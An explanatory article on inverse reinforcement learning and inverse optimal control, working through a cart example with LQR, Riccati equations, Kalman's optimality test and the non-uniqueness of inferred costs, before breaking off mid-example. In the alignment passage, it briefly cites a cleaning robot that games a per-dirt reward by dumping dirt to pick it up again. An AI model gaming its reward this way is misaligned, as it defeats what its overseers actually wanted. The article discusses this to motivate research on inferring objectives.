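# Inferring an agent's objective from its behaviour: inverse reinforcement learning and inverse optimal control

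## What the observer sees and what it tries to infer

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's objective from a record of its behaviour. Control engineers usually call it inverse optimal control. *Online Observer-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Self, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) uses the two names for one problem, while *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) calls them related topics. The agent can be a person, an animal or a machine. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) mentions a labour economist who watches workers choose between job offers, a health economist who wants to know how physicians trade risk against benefit, and an engineer who records expert pilots flying a helicopter. Each observer has a record of situations and choices, but not of how much the agent liked the results.

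Suppose someone pushes a cart along a straight, frictionless track until it stands at a mark, while an observer films it. From the film, the observer can read the cart's position and speed and, knowing its mass, calculate how hard the pusher pushes. The observer must infer what the pusher is trying to minimise, which may be time. Tedrake (2024) works through this case in *Underactuated Robotics*, using a brick of unit mass and a limit on the force. The quickest way to the target is to push as hard as possible and then, from one critical moment on, brake as hard as possible. If the pusher instead minimises a penalty that accumulates over time and grows with the square of the distance, the brick approaches the target exponentially, ever more slowly. Full thrust followed by full braking therefore suggests that the pusher is minimising time, while a gradual easing-off suggests the squared-distance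 penalty. Once the observer has settled on the second kind of objective, it is harder to infer how much the pusher minds distance, speed and effort relative to one another.

### States, policies and values

The state of a system is what one must know about it now to predict how it will respond to what the agent does next. The cart's state consists of its position x1, measured from the mark, and its velocity x2. The input u is what the agent applies to the system, here the force. Machine learning researchers call it an action. The dynamics are the rule for how the state changes, given the current state and input. With a mass of one, force equals acceleration, so the cart's dynamics are ẋ1 = x2 and ẋ2 = u, where the dot means "rate of change".

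A policy, or controller, is the rule by which the agent turns states into inputs. A cost is a penalty assigned at each moment to the current state and input, and a reward is a cost with the sign reversed. Control theory mostly uses costs, while machine learning mostly uses rewards. The agent tries to optimize the total over time, so it may accept a large effort now to avoid a long stay far from its target. Many models also include a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now counts for 0.9³, or about 0.73. The value function V gives, for each state, the best total the agent can obtain from there onward.

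The forward problem, called both reinforcement learning and optimal control, is to find the best policy, or controller, given the dynamics and a cost that expresses the objective. In the inverse problem, the observer knows the dynamics, sees the policy or a sample of the behaviour it produces, and tries to infer the underlying cost and value function. Every method for the inverse problem uses the equations of the forward problem, so those come first.

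They are simplest when time moves in steps. In a Markov decision process the system is in a state s, the agent picks an action a, and the next state s′ follows with a probability P(s′ | s, a) that depends on nothing earlier. In the form that course slides from the University of Washington give it, the Bellman equation for the optimal value is

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ·V(s′)]

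The sum Σ runs over all possible next states, and r(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step. The value of a state is the expected sum of the best action's immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. An optimal policy picks an action that attains the maximum. On a three-cell track with the target at one end, a reward of -1 for each step and γ = 0.9, the value is 0 at the target, -1 in the cell beside it and -1 + 0.9·(-1) = -1.9 in the farthest cell.

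In this setting, the observer's data are triples of a state, an action and the state that followed. Kang points out that the problem is an inverse one because the rewards are missing.

For a system that moves continuously, like the cart, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation does the same work:

0 = min over u of [ℓ(x, u) + ∇V(x)·f(x, u)]

Here x is the state, ℓ(x, u) is the cost per unit of time, f(x, u) is the rate of change of the state under the dynamics, and ∇V(x) is the slope of the value function in each direction of the state. The second term is therefore the rate at which the remaining cost changes as the system moves. Under the best input, the remaining cost falls exactly as fast as cost accumulates, so the two terms cancel. Under any worse input, cost accumulates faster than the remaining cost falls, so the sum is positive. This version has no discount factor, but the total cost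 stays finite because the cart can approach a state where the cost is zero.

The equation can also be used to test whether a proposed value function and controller are optimal. Under some technical conditions, both are optimal if the value function is smooth, zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and the controller attains the equation's minimum in every state, with that minimum equal to zero. Tedrake stresses how easy this test is, since it requires checking a condition on derivatives but not adding up the cost of a trajectory.

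Guessing a value function is hard in general, but there is one important family of problems where a guess of the right shape always works. In the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) the dynamics are linear, ẋ = Ax + Bu, and the cost is quadratic, xᵀQx + uᵀRu. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself and B how the input enters. Q holds the weights on the state, R holds the weights on the input, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row (or swaps the rows and columns of a matrix). R must be positive definite, meaning that every nonzero input costs something. Tedrake (2009), in *Analytical Optimal Control with the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Sufficiency Theorem*, tries a value function that is itself quadratic, V(x) = xᵀSx with a symmetric matrix S. The slope of the bracket with respect to u is then zero at

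u = -R⁻¹BᵀSx = -Kx

so the best controller is linear, and the matrix K = R⁻¹BᵀS is its gain. Putting this input back into the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation leaves a condition on S alone, the Riccati equation:

0 = SA + AᵀS - SBR⁻¹BᵀS + Q

Everything in it except S comes from the dynamics and the cost. Solving it for S solves the forward problem.

### The forward problem solved for the cart

Let the pusher's cost be x1² + 2·x2² + u². Being one unit away from the mark then costs 1 per unit of time, moving at unit speed costs 2, and pushing with unit force costs 1. In matrix form, with a semicolon between rows, A = [0 1; 0 0], B = [0; 1], Q = [1 0; 0 2] and R = 1. The unknown matrix is S = [s11 s12; s12 s22], and the Riccati equation breaks into three ordinary equations:

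1 - s12² = 0

s11 - s12·s22 = 0

2 + 2·s12 - s22² = 0

From the first, s12 is 1 or -1. If it were -1, the third equation would make s22 zero and the second would make s11 zero, leaving a value function of -2·x1·x2. That is negative in some states, which is impossible for a total of charges that are never negative. So s12 = 1. The third equation then gives s22² = 4, and the positive root s22 = 2 is the only one that keeps the value function positive. The second gives s11 = 2. Hence S = [2 1; 1 2], K = [1 2], and

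optimal controller: u = -x1 - 2·x2

value function: V = 2·x1² + 2·x1·x2 + 2·x2²

The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation confirms it. The slopes of V are 4·x1 + 2·x2 and 2·x1 + 4·x2, so the bracket reads

x1² + 2·x2² + u² + (4·x1 + 2·x2)·x2 + (2·x1 + 4·x2)·u

Its minimum over u lies at u = -x1 - 2·x2, and with that input all the terms cancel.

Under this controller, if the cart starts at rest one unit from the mark, the pusher first applies a force of 1 towards the mark. The force falls to zero after one unit of time, and from then on the pusher brakes gently as the cart approaches the mark without overshooting. The value function gives a total cost of V(1, 0) = 2, which matches the sum of the costs along the way: 1.25 for distance, 0.5 for speed and 0.25 for effort.

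The weights affect how the pusher behaves. Tedrake solves the same problem with a weight of 1 on velocity instead of 2 and finds the controller u = -x1 - √3·x2. Raising the weight from 1 to 2 therefore raises the second gain from about 1.73 to 2 and leaves the first unchanged. A pusher who minds speed more damps the motion more, and the observer can measure the damping.

But the observer can't determine the scale of the pusher's cost from the film. If the cost were 10·x1² + 20·x2² + 10·u², the film would look the same, because multiplying every weight by ten doesn't change which of two ways of pushing has the lower cost. A cost of zero also fits, since it makes every input equally good. Self and colleagues run into both problems when they write the inverse problem as a set of equations for the unknown weights, and they exclude both by assuming that the observer already knows one of the weights.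 That assumption only fixes the scale, and other ambiguity remains. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the inverse problem inherently ill-posed, because several reward functions may lead to the same optimal policy.

### How the problem arose

Bellman, after whom the equation above is named, also worked early on the inverse problem. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) started from an optimal policy and the system's constraints and looked for the criterion "function or functions" that lead to that policy. They found methods for solving some simple cases. A year later, Rudolf Kalman asked which linear controllers of linear systems are optimal for some quadratic cost.

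In the 1980s, economists independently began to estimate people's preferences from sequences of choices, using dynamic discrete choice models. In these models, an agent's payoff includes a random shock that the economist never sees. Kang proves that, with the usual assumption about the distribution of the shocks, such a model predicts exactly the same behaviour as a standard model in inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent gets a bonus for acting randomly. An observer therefore could not tell the two models apart from data on states and actions, however much there was.

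In machine learning, the problem dates from Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). Two years later, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal in a Markov decision process, and derived three algorithms for choosing among them. Two of the algorithms need the complete policy, while the third needs only a finite set of observed trajectories, which is closer to what an observer usually has.

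### Copying, predicting, explaining, serving

How much of the objective an observer has to recover depends on what the answer is for.

An observer that only wants to copy the agent doesn't need to infer a cost function. It can fit a function directly from states to inputs, a method that roboticists call behaviour cloning. For the cart, if the observer knows that the controller is linear and the film is free of noise, two moments are enough. At the start the position is 1, the velocity is 0 and the force is -1, which gives the first gain; any later moment gives the second. An observer that does infer a reward may not need the right one. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state. A policy that collects the same discounted total of every feature as the expert then earns the same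 reward, whatever the weights are. Their algorithm finds a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's own reward, but it may not recover that reward.

Predicting the agent under new conditions takes more than a copy of its controller. If the cart is loaded until its mass is 2, the same force produces half the acceleration. Solving the Riccati equation again with the same cost gives u = -x1 - √6·x2, with a second gain of about 2.45. The copied controller's second gain is still 2, so it now predicts the wrong force, while the cost still gives the right one. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives this as a main reason to want the reward, since a small change in the environment can make a learned policy useless when the reward still applies. Course slides from McGill University (2024) presuppose that the reward is the most succinct description of a task as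 well as a transferable one. For the cart, the cost is no more succinct than the controller, because it has three weights, or two once the scale is set, and the controller has two gains. The cost's advantage here is that it still applies after the mass changes, but only if the observer has found the pusher's cost, or one that stays equivalent to it when the dynamics change.

An observer who wants to explain behaviour needs more than a cost that predicts it well. Ng and Russell described this use at the outset as finding the reward that a natural system optimises, and the McGill slides give bee foraging and birdsong as examples. Here the observer makes a claim about what goes on inside the animal, and the objective is only part of that. A pusher who always stops short of the mark may dislike the last bit of effort or may be mistaken about where the mark is. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially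 Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) treats inverse reinforcement learning and inverse optimal control as solving parts of a larger problem, which is to infer an agent's whole internal model. Its test case is a neuroscience task in which the agent must catch fireflies in virtual reality while some relevant quantities are hidden, so its actions depend on its beliefs.

Serving the agent's wishes requires the observer to infer the most. A machine that acts on a person's behalf will bring about situations that the person never reached alone, and it has to know how the person would value them, which past behaviour may reveal little about. The machine must also keep the person's objective separate from its own. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a robot that can learn, by watching people in the morning,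 that they want coffee. The robot's objective should be for the person to have coffee, not to get coffee for itself.

This last aim drew in researchers on AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trace the worry back to Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people who can't interfere with a machine once it is running had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they want. People are bad at writing such purposes down. For example, if a cleaning robot is rewarded for each bit of dirt it picks up, its optimal policy is to dump the dirt out and pick it up again. If a machine could infer the objective from people's behaviour, nobody would have to write it down.

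Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think that this is too simple, for two reasons. The coffee problem is the less serious one, and it can be fixed by rewarding the robot from the beginning for how well things go for the human. The more serious objection concerns the data. The standard inverse problem assumes that the agent behaves as it would if nobody were watching, but efficient behaviour is often a poor demonstration. A person who makes coffee quickly never shows the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do when the pot has stayed on the hot plate too long. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore model the situation as a two-player game in which both players receive the same reward but only the human knows what it is. They prove that acting optimally in isolation is in general not the human's best strategy. In a grid navigation task, an expert's direct route taught the robot little beyond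 where the highest reward lay. A route chosen to teach passed both high-reward places, and the robot's estimate improved.

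## When a controller is optimal for some cost

An observer who measures the gains 1 and 2 on the cart will find a cost that explains them, because those gains were derived from a cost. There is no such guarantee when the controller's origin is unknown. Suppose the measured controller is u = -x1 - x2. It brings the cart to rest at the mark, although a cart released at rest one unit away overshoots by 0.16 units before swinging back and settling. But there may be no cost for which this controller is optimal, and the observer should check whether one exists before trying to estimate it.

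### Running the Riccati equation backwards

The observer starts from the gain and works back to the cost. Setting R = 1 only fixes the scale, and then K = BᵀS. For the cart, B = [0; 1] picks out the bottom row of S, so the two measured gains are two of its entries: s12 = k1 and s22 = k2. Only s11 remains unknown. The Riccati equation, solved for Q instead of S, reads Q = KᵀK - SA - AᵀS. Written out as a charge on the state, this is

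k1²·x1² + 2·(k1·k2 - s11)·x1·x2 + (k2² - 2·k1)·x2²

With gains (1, 2) and s11 = 2, the middle term vanishes and we recover the original cost x1² + 2·x2². (Other values of s11 give other costs for the same controller, which the next section covers.) With gains (1, 1), the weight on x2² is 1 - 2 = -1 whatever the value of s11, so the cost would have to reward speed. If the observer requires the state cost to be nonnegative, no quadratic cost explains this controller, even though it is stable.

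For the cart, a stable controller is optimal for some quadratic cost of this kind exactly when k2² ≥ 2·k1. In engineering terms, the damping ratio k2/(2·√k1), which measures how fast an oscillation dies out, must be at least 1/√2 (about 0.707). Gains (1, 2) meet this condition with a ratio of 1, while gains (1, 1) fail it with a ratio of 0.5. The difference is visible on film as overshoot. At a ratio of 0.707, a cart released from rest runs past the mark by 4.3% of its starting distance, and any larger overshoot rules out every cost in the class. The test is hard to apply near the boundary, because gains (1, 1.41) fail and gains (1, 1.42) pass, and few observers can measure a gain that precisely.

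### Kalman's theorem

Kalman proved the general version in 1964. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, list the assumptions. The system is linear with constant coefficients and has one input. The controller is linear and constant, and it reads every state variable directly. The cost is quadratic. To exclude degenerate cases, the input must be able to take the system from any state to any other in finite time (controllability), and every change in the state must affect the controller (observability). Under these assumptions, a stable controller is optimal for some cost with a nonnegative state term if and only if the absolute value of its return difference is at least 1 at every frequency.

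To see what a return difference is, cut the loop between the pusher and the cart. Someone else now applies a force to the cart that swings back and forth with amplitude 1 and frequency ω, while the pusher watches and reports what force the controller would call for. Force equals acceleration, so the cart's position swings with amplitude 1/ω² and its velocity with amplitude 1/ω. The controller turns these swings into a force of its own. The loop gain L is the factor, with a minus sign, by which the force that comes back differs from the force that went in. It is a complex number because the returning force is out of step with the original, and a complex number can record both the size and the timing. In general

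L(jω) = K·(jωI - A)⁻¹·B

where j is the square root of -1 and I is the identity matrix. For the cart this comes to L = -k1/ω² - j·k2/ω. The force sent in is 1 and the force that returns is -L, so the difference between them is 1 + L. That is the return difference.

Its squared size for the cart is

|1 + L|² = (1 - k1/ω²)² + k2²/ω² = 1 + (k2² - 2·k1)/ω² + k1²/ω⁴

For gains (1, 2) this equals (1 + 1/ω²)², which is above 1 at every frequency. For gains (1, 1) it is 1 - 1/ω² + 1/ω⁴, which is below 1 when ω exceeds 1. Its minimum is at ω = √2, where |1 + L| is √0.75, or about 0.87. In general the expression stays at or above 1 at all frequencies only if k2² ≥ 2·k1, since at high frequencies the 1/ω⁴ term is too small to offset a negative 1/ω² term. So Kalman's test and the backwards Riccati equation agree.

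They agree because the coefficients k1² and k2² - 2·k1 are the weights on squared position and squared speed from the backwards calculation. When the force oscillates with amplitude 1, squared position is proportional to 1/ω⁴ and squared speed to 1/ω². The squared return difference is therefore the total cost of shaking the cart at that frequency, divided by the cost of the force alone. A value below 1 means that the motion has a negative cost. Conversely, if the excess over 1 is not negative at any frequency, it factors into a complex expression times its conjugate, and the factor gives a state cost that is a square.

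The condition also matters to engineers who have no interest in hidden objectives. If L equals -1 at some frequency, the loop returns exactly the force that went in and can sustain an oscillation by itself. *Guaranteed gain and phase margins for LQR* describes |1 + L| as the distance between -1 and the Nyquist plot, the curve that L traces in the complex plane as the frequency changes. An optimal controller's curve stays outside the disc of radius 1 around -1. Molander and Willems, in *Synthesis of State Feedback Control Laws*, credit Kalman's inequality with giving these controllers a degree of robustness. Under the inequality, L's direction differs from that of -1 by at least 60 degrees wherever L has size 1. This angle, the phase margin, is 76 degrees for gains (1, 2) but only 52 for gains (1, 1).

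Obermayer and Muckler state the theorem another way, as the claim that a controller is optimal if and only if feedback reduces the effect of variations in the components. Closing the loop divides the effect of a disturbance at the input by 1 + L. With gains (1, 1), feedback increases the effect of disturbances at frequencies above 1, which never happens with an optimal controller that has one input.

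### Several inputs

With several inputs, KB becomes a matrix and the theorem is no longer enough. In 1973 Antony Jameson and Eliezer Kreindler worked out when a suitable cost exists. Their conditions concern KB, which describes how the controller responds to a sudden disturbance at the inputs. A disturbance v moves the state by Bv, and the controller responds with -KBv.

For an optimal controller, K = R⁻¹BᵀS, so RKB equals the symmetric matrix BᵀSB. Yokoyama (1969), in *The Inverse Problem of the Optimal Regulator*, reports this symmetry as an earlier finding by Suga and notes that it is trivial in Kalman's setting, where KB is a single number. The observer doesn't know R, but a positive definite R that makes RKB symmetric exists exactly when KB has as many linearly independent real eigenvectors as there are inputs. An eigenvector here is a direction in which the controller responds to a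 kick along the same line.

Suppose an agent sets the velocity of a puck directly, in two dimensions, so that ẋ = u, and its controller is K = [1 1; -1 1]. The puck spirals stably into the target, but the controller responds to every push partly sideways, so KB has no real eigenvectors. No quadratic cost of the form xᵀQx + uᵀRu makes the spiral optimal, whatever the signs of the weights in Q.

If the total cost can never be negative, the eigenvalues of KB must also be zero or positive, and KB must have the same rank as K. The rank condition excludes, for example, a pusher who reacts only to position. If the cart has some friction, so that ẋ2 = -x2 + u, and the pusher applies u = -x1, the cart settles at the mark. But a kick changes only the velocity, which this pusher ignores, so KB is zero although K is not. The value function would then need s22 = 0 and s12 = 1, which would make it negative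 in some states.

What remains of the test therefore depends on whether the state cost may be negative. Suppose that it may, and that the agent compares only inputs that eventually bring the system to rest. The cost of any such input is then

x(0)ᵀS·x(0) + ∫ (u + Kx)ᵀR(u + Kx) dt

where x(0) is the starting state. The first term is fixed and the second is smallest, at zero, when u = -Kx. Nothing in this argument needs a positive Q. With independent inputs, the eigenvector condition alone then decides whether a stable controller is optimal, and with one input it always holds. So every stable controller of the cart is optimal for some cost. For gains (1, 1) that cost is x1² - x2² + u², with the value function (x1 + x2)². The pusher pays for distance and effort and earns a credit for speed.

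If the state cost must instead be non-negative, the conditions on KB are still necessary but no longer sufficient, and a condition on the return difference is needed again. Fujii and Narazaki (1984), in *A complete optimality condition in the inverse problem of optimal control*, completely characterised the optimal controllers for this case by adding a geometric condition to the one on the return difference. They regard the need for the geometric condition as an essential difference between single-input and multi-input problems.

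### Other powers

Quadratic costs are convenient, but people and animals may not use them. Yokoyama's thesis shows that a more general polynomial state cost still would not make gains (1, 1) optimal if the effort cost stays quadratic. Under that condition, if a linear controller is optimal for a controllable linear system, any nonnegative polynomial state cost must be quadratic.

Changing the charge for effort does let in new controllers. Brockett, in *Optimal Linear Systems with Polynomial …*, charges u²ʳ for effort, where r = 1 is the quadratic case, and allows any never-negative polynomial in the state. For r above 1 most of these costs have nonlinear optimal controllers, but there are exceptions. The controller u = -x1 - (4/3)·x2 fails Kalman's test, because (4/3)² is less than 2. Yet it is optimal for

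81·x1⁴ + 540·x1²·x2² + 336·x1·x2³ + 64·x2⁴ + 27·u⁴

This cost is zero when the cart stands at the mark and nobody pushes, and positive otherwise. An observer who considers only quadratic costs would wrongly conclude that this pusher optimises nothing.

Brockett finds that the Nyquist plot must now avoid a smaller disc, which for the cart means k2² ≥ 2r/(2r - 1)·k1. The lowest damping ratio that meets this bound falls from 0.707 for squares to 0.577 for fourth powers, and approaches 0.5 as the power grows. Brockett wrongly takes the bound to be sufficient for the cart as well as necessary. Gains (1, 1.2) meet it for fourth powers, but with an effort cost of u⁴, no state cost that makes them optimal is nonnegative everywhere. The state cost has one free coefficient, on x1³·x2, which must be below -57 to keep the cost from being negative at position 1 and velocity -8, but above -24 to do the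 same at position 1 and velocity 1. The smaller disc still excludes gains (1, 1) for every power.

### Products of state and input

The test collapses altogether once the cost may contain products of the state and the input, which control theorists call cross terms. Take any linear controller u = -Kx with one input, and consider the cost

(u + Kx)² = u² + 2·u·Kx + (Kx)²

The cost (u + Kx)² is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the agent does what the controller prescribes. The controller is therefore optimal, and the value function is zero in every state. This holds for gains (1, 1), and also for u = x1, which drives the cart away from the mark ever faster. Obermayer and Muckler warned in 1965 that, with a free choice of loss function, one can call even an unstable system optimal. With several inputs, the sum of squares |u + Kx|² makes the spiralling puck's controller optimal in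 the same way.

Kreindler and Jameson (1972), in *Optimality of linear control systems*, proved that every linear system with a linear controller is optimal for some quadratic cost with a cross term. They also showed that if the cost can depend on derivatives of the input, even controllers with internal memory are optimal, provided they are linear, finite-dimensional and smooth enough. The same problem and remedy appear in discrete time. Nguyen and Dao (2026), in *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty*, construct a stabilising gain that is not optimal for any standard quadratic cost, and address this by adding a cross term.

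One might object that (u + Kx)² is a cheat, since it amounts to a wish to follow the controller. The agent doesn't care where the cart is, only whether its own force matches the formula. But excluding this degenerate cost doesn't save the test. For gains (1, 1), take

2·x1² + x1·x2 + x2² + 3·x1·u + 2·x2·u + 2·u²

This cost is positive except when the cart is at rest at the mark with no force on it. Its value function, 1.5·x1² + x1·x2 + x2², is positive too. Setting the derivative of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman bracket with respect to u to zero gives 4·u + 4·x1 + 4·x2 = 0, so u = -x1 - x2. Along the optimal path, the cost per unit of time is x1² + x2², which looks like an ordinary penalty on distance and speed.

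The term 3·x1·u makes this possible. For the cart, u is the rate of change of x2, so x1·u equals the rate of change of x1·x2, minus x2². Over a complete run that ends at the mark, the rate of change of x1·x2 adds up to an amount that depends only on the starting state, which leaves -x2², a credit for speed. The products x1·x2 and x2·u also add up to amounts fixed by the starting state. Removing all these fixed amounts leaves a cost of 2·(x1² - x2² + u²), twice the one with a negative weight on speed. The cross term therefore gives speed a negative weight overall, even though the full cost is positive at every moment.

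A cross term can be reasonable. Force times velocity, for example, is mechanical power, which the objective of a person or a motor may well penalize. Engineers also add cross terms on purpose. Grimble (1979), in *Optimal control of linear systems with crossproduct weighting*, recommends them because they let the return difference enter the unit circle, which Kalman's condition forbids, allowing a wider range of transient responses. An observer therefore can't rule out cross terms on principle and needs a reason from outside the data to exclude them.

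### When optimality is a testable claim

The claim that an agent optimises a cost can therefore be false only if the class of allowed costs is restricted. Every linear controller is optimal for some quadratic cost with cross terms, so if all such costs are allowed, finding one that fits gives the observer no information about the agent. If the cost must instead be quadratic with no cross terms and a state part that is never negative, an optimal pusher cannot let the cart overshoot by more than 4.3%. A film in which the cart stays within this limit is some evidence that the pusher optimises such a cost.

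The evidence is stronger the more the class excludes, and how much it excludes depends on the system as well as on the cost. Obermayer and Muckler work out a case with a single state variable, ẋ = -a·x + u, and controller u = -K·x. The state weight is then K·(K + 2a), which is positive for all positive a and K, so an observer of such a system could never find the agent suboptimal, even within the narrow class.

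Their own data were hard to fit within the narrow class. They took published mathematical models of people doing tracking tasks, in which an operator watches a displayed error and moves a control to cancel it. They combined each model with the dynamics of the machine, left out the operator's reaction delay, and solved for the state weights, assuming the cost contained no products of different state variables. For several of the systems with more than one state variable, some weights came out negative, as if the operator wanted more error. The weight on the third state variable was negative in all eight measurements of one group.

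These operators would not count as optimal under Kalman's theorem. Obermayer and Muckler list other possibilities. The operators may have minimised the absolute error, which no quadratic cost captures. Their responses may have included predictions of variables that the model treats as missing. Or they may have responded to higher derivatives of the error, but too weakly for the original experiments to detect. In all the troublesome systems, the controller ignored some of the state variables, like the pusher who ignores speed. When Obermayer and Muckler added a moderate response to a missing variable in one model, they found a cost with acceptable weights.

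Any of these explanations may be right, and the data aren't enough to tell which, because most of the conditions had only one subject. But each explanation keeps the hypothesis of optimality by changing the class of costs, the operator's assumed knowledge or the measured controller. Measuring the same behaviour more precisely can settle only the last of these.

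## All the costs that explain one linear controller

The gains (1, 2) pass Kalman's test, so at least one quadratic cost makes them optimal. The scale of that cost is arbitrary, but even with the scale fixed, costs with different weights and value functions make the same gains optimal. For the cart, we can write down all of these costs.

### Linear equations for Q, R and S

Running the Riccati equation backwards works in the same way when R is an unknown matrix. The gain formula becomes BᵀS = RK, which turns the squared term SBR⁻¹BᵀS into KᵀRK, and two matrix equations remain:

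BᵀS = RK

Q = KᵀRK - SA - AᵀS

A, B and K are known, and the equations are linear in the unknowns Q, R and S. If the controller is stable, every solution with a positive definite R and a nonnegative Q gives a cost that explains it, as long as the agent compares only inputs that bring the system to rest. The solution's S gives the value function.

Town, Morrison and Kamalapurkar (2022), in *Nonuniqueness and Convergence to Equivalent Solutions in Observer-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same conditions to raw data. Each recorded pair of a state and an input gives equations that are linear in the entries of the three matrices. Like Self and colleagues, they set the scale by fixing one weight in advance. They call a solution equivalent if it satisfies the Riccati equation and gives the agent's gain. They look for any equivalent solution because the true one generally can't be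 identified from the data.

Counting shows how much remains open. With n state variables and m inputs, a symmetric n-by-n matrix has n(n + 1)/2 separate entries, so Q and S bring n(n + 1) unknowns and R another m(m + 1)/2. Against them stand mn ordinary equations from the first matrix equation and n(n + 1)/2 from the second. For the cart, with two state variables and one input, that makes seven unknowns and five equations. Writing r for the single entry of R, the equations for gains (1, 2) are

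s12 = r

s22 = 2r

q11 = r

q12 = 2r - s11

q22 = 4r - 2·s12 = 2r

The observer can choose r and s11 freely. Changing r rescales the whole cost. Increasing s11 changes the value function and lowers the weight on the product of position and velocity.

With n state variables and m inputs, m + (n - m)(n - m + 1)/2 directions stay free if the equations are independent. The second term grows quickly as n - m increases. Two masses on springs with a motor on each have four state variables and two inputs, which gives 23 unknowns and 18 equations, so 5 directions are free. A chain of six masses with four motors has 166 unknowns and 126 equations, so 40 directions are free.

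### The family for gains (1, 2)

Set r = 1 and write c for q12. The costs that explain the pusher are then

x1² + 2c·x1·x2 + 2·x2² + u²

with the value function

V = (2 - c)·x1² + 2·x1·x2 + 2·x2²

The state cost is nonnegative as long as c² ≤ 2, so c can lie anywhere between about -1.41 and 1.41. We first derived the gains from the cost with c = 0. A nonzero c adds -c·x1² to the value function.

These costs describe pushers with different preferences. When the cart approaches the mark, x1 and x2 have opposite signs, so their product is negative. A positive c therefore lowers the state cost when the cart is approaching and raises it when the cart is moving away, while a negative c does the reverse. At c = √2 the state cost reduces to (x1 + √2·x2)², which is zero whenever the cart is heading back at a speed equal to its distance from the mark divided by √2. This pusher doesn't mind being far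 from the mark as long as the cart is returning at that speed.

One might expect a pusher who pays extra for approaching to take longer about it. But nothing the pusher does can change the total of these charges. On the track, x2 is the rate of change of x1, so

2c·x1·x2 = d/dt (c·x1²)

Over a run that ends at the mark, the term adds up to the final value of c·x1², which is zero, minus its starting value. The sum is -c·x1(0)² whether the run approaches the mark slowly, approaches it quickly or overshoots it three times. Because the term changes the total cost of every way of pushing by the same amount, it doesn't change which way is best.

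Kalman's test cannot detect c either. When someone shakes the cart back and forth, its position and velocity are a quarter of a cycle out of phase, so their product averages to zero over each cycle and c drops out of the return difference.

The ambiguity matters to an observer who wants the value function. For a cart at rest one unit from the mark, V is 2 - c, which ranges from 0.59 to 3.41. The observer can predict every push and still be uncertain by a factor of almost six about how bad the situation is for the pusher.

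Different non-quadratic costs can also yield the same controller. In *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory*, Casti (1980) derived necessary and sufficient conditions for two general cost integrals to do so under fixed dynamics, and recovered the known linear-quadratic results as a special case. In Markov decision processes, the corresponding change of reward is called potential shaping.

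### Where the costs stop agreeing

The argument used the fact that x2 is the rate of change of x1, which is part of the dynamics. Loading the cart until its mass is 2 doesn't change that fact, so every cost in the family gives the same new controller, and the observer can predict it without knowing c.

Suppose instead that the position leaks back towards the mark at a rate a:

ẋ1 = -a·x1 + x2, ẋ2 = u

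Now x2 is only the part of the cart's velocity that the pusher controls. Since x2 = ẋ1 + a·x1, the product term becomes

2c·x1·x2 = d/dt (c·x1²) + 2ac·x1²

The derivative still adds up to a fixed amount, but the rest is an ordinary charge for distance. The effective weight on squared position is 1 + 2ac, so the pushers no longer agree. Solving the Riccati equation for a = 1 gives these gains:

| c | Gains without the leak | Gains with the leak |
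|---|---|---|
| -1 | (1, 2) | (-0.24, 1.24) |
| 0 | (1, 2) | (0.19, 1.54) |
| 1 | (1, 2) | (0.50, 1.73) |

With the cart one unit from the mark and x2 = 0, the last two pushers push towards the mark, one more than twice as hard as the other. The pusher with c = -1 pushes away from it, because its cost is reduced whenever x1 and x2 have the same sign. On the original track, any reduction gained as the cart moved away from the mark was cancelled as it returned. The leaking cart drifts back by itself, so the pusher can keep some of the reduction.

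If the pusher's true c is not 0, an observer who chose c = 0 because it looks simplest will therefore predict the wrong force in the leaking system. The observer could not have detected this error from any amount of film from the original track.

### Several inputs

Jameson and Kreindler's general formula builds the whole family for any linear controller that passes the existence test. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator*, use it in this form, apart from the sign of K. Choose a positive definite R for which RKB is symmetric. Then

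S = KᵀR(RKB)⁺RK + Y

where Y is any symmetric matrix with YB = 0. The raised plus sign marks the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse whenever there is one. Q then follows from the second linear equation, and the observer keeps the solutions in which it is nonnegative.

For the cart, KB = 2 and the first term of S is [0.5 1; 1 2]. Only the top left entry of Y can be nonzero, and it equals 1.5 - c, so choosing Y is the same as choosing c, the freedom described earlier. This freedom disappears when there are as many independent inputs as state variables, because then YB = 0 implies Y = 0.

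The choice of R matters more with several inputs. If KB has m different eigenvalues, the observer can choose m positive numbers, one for each eigenvector, and any change other than scaling them all together gives a different objective. Equal eigenvalues allow even more choices of R. For example, if the agent sets the puck's velocity directly, ẋ = u, and the puck heads straight for the target, u = -x, then any positive definite R explains the behaviour, with Q = R. The agent could mind errors to the east a hundred times as much as errors to the north, and the puck would still travel in a straight line.

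One might hope that this happens only when the coordinates have nothing to do with each other. But let the second coordinate push the first:

ẋ1 = x2 + u1, ẋ2 = u2

and let the controller be u1 = -2·x1, u2 = -3·x2. It is optimal for

r1·(4·x1² - 4·x1·x2 + u1²) + r2·(9·x2² + u2²)

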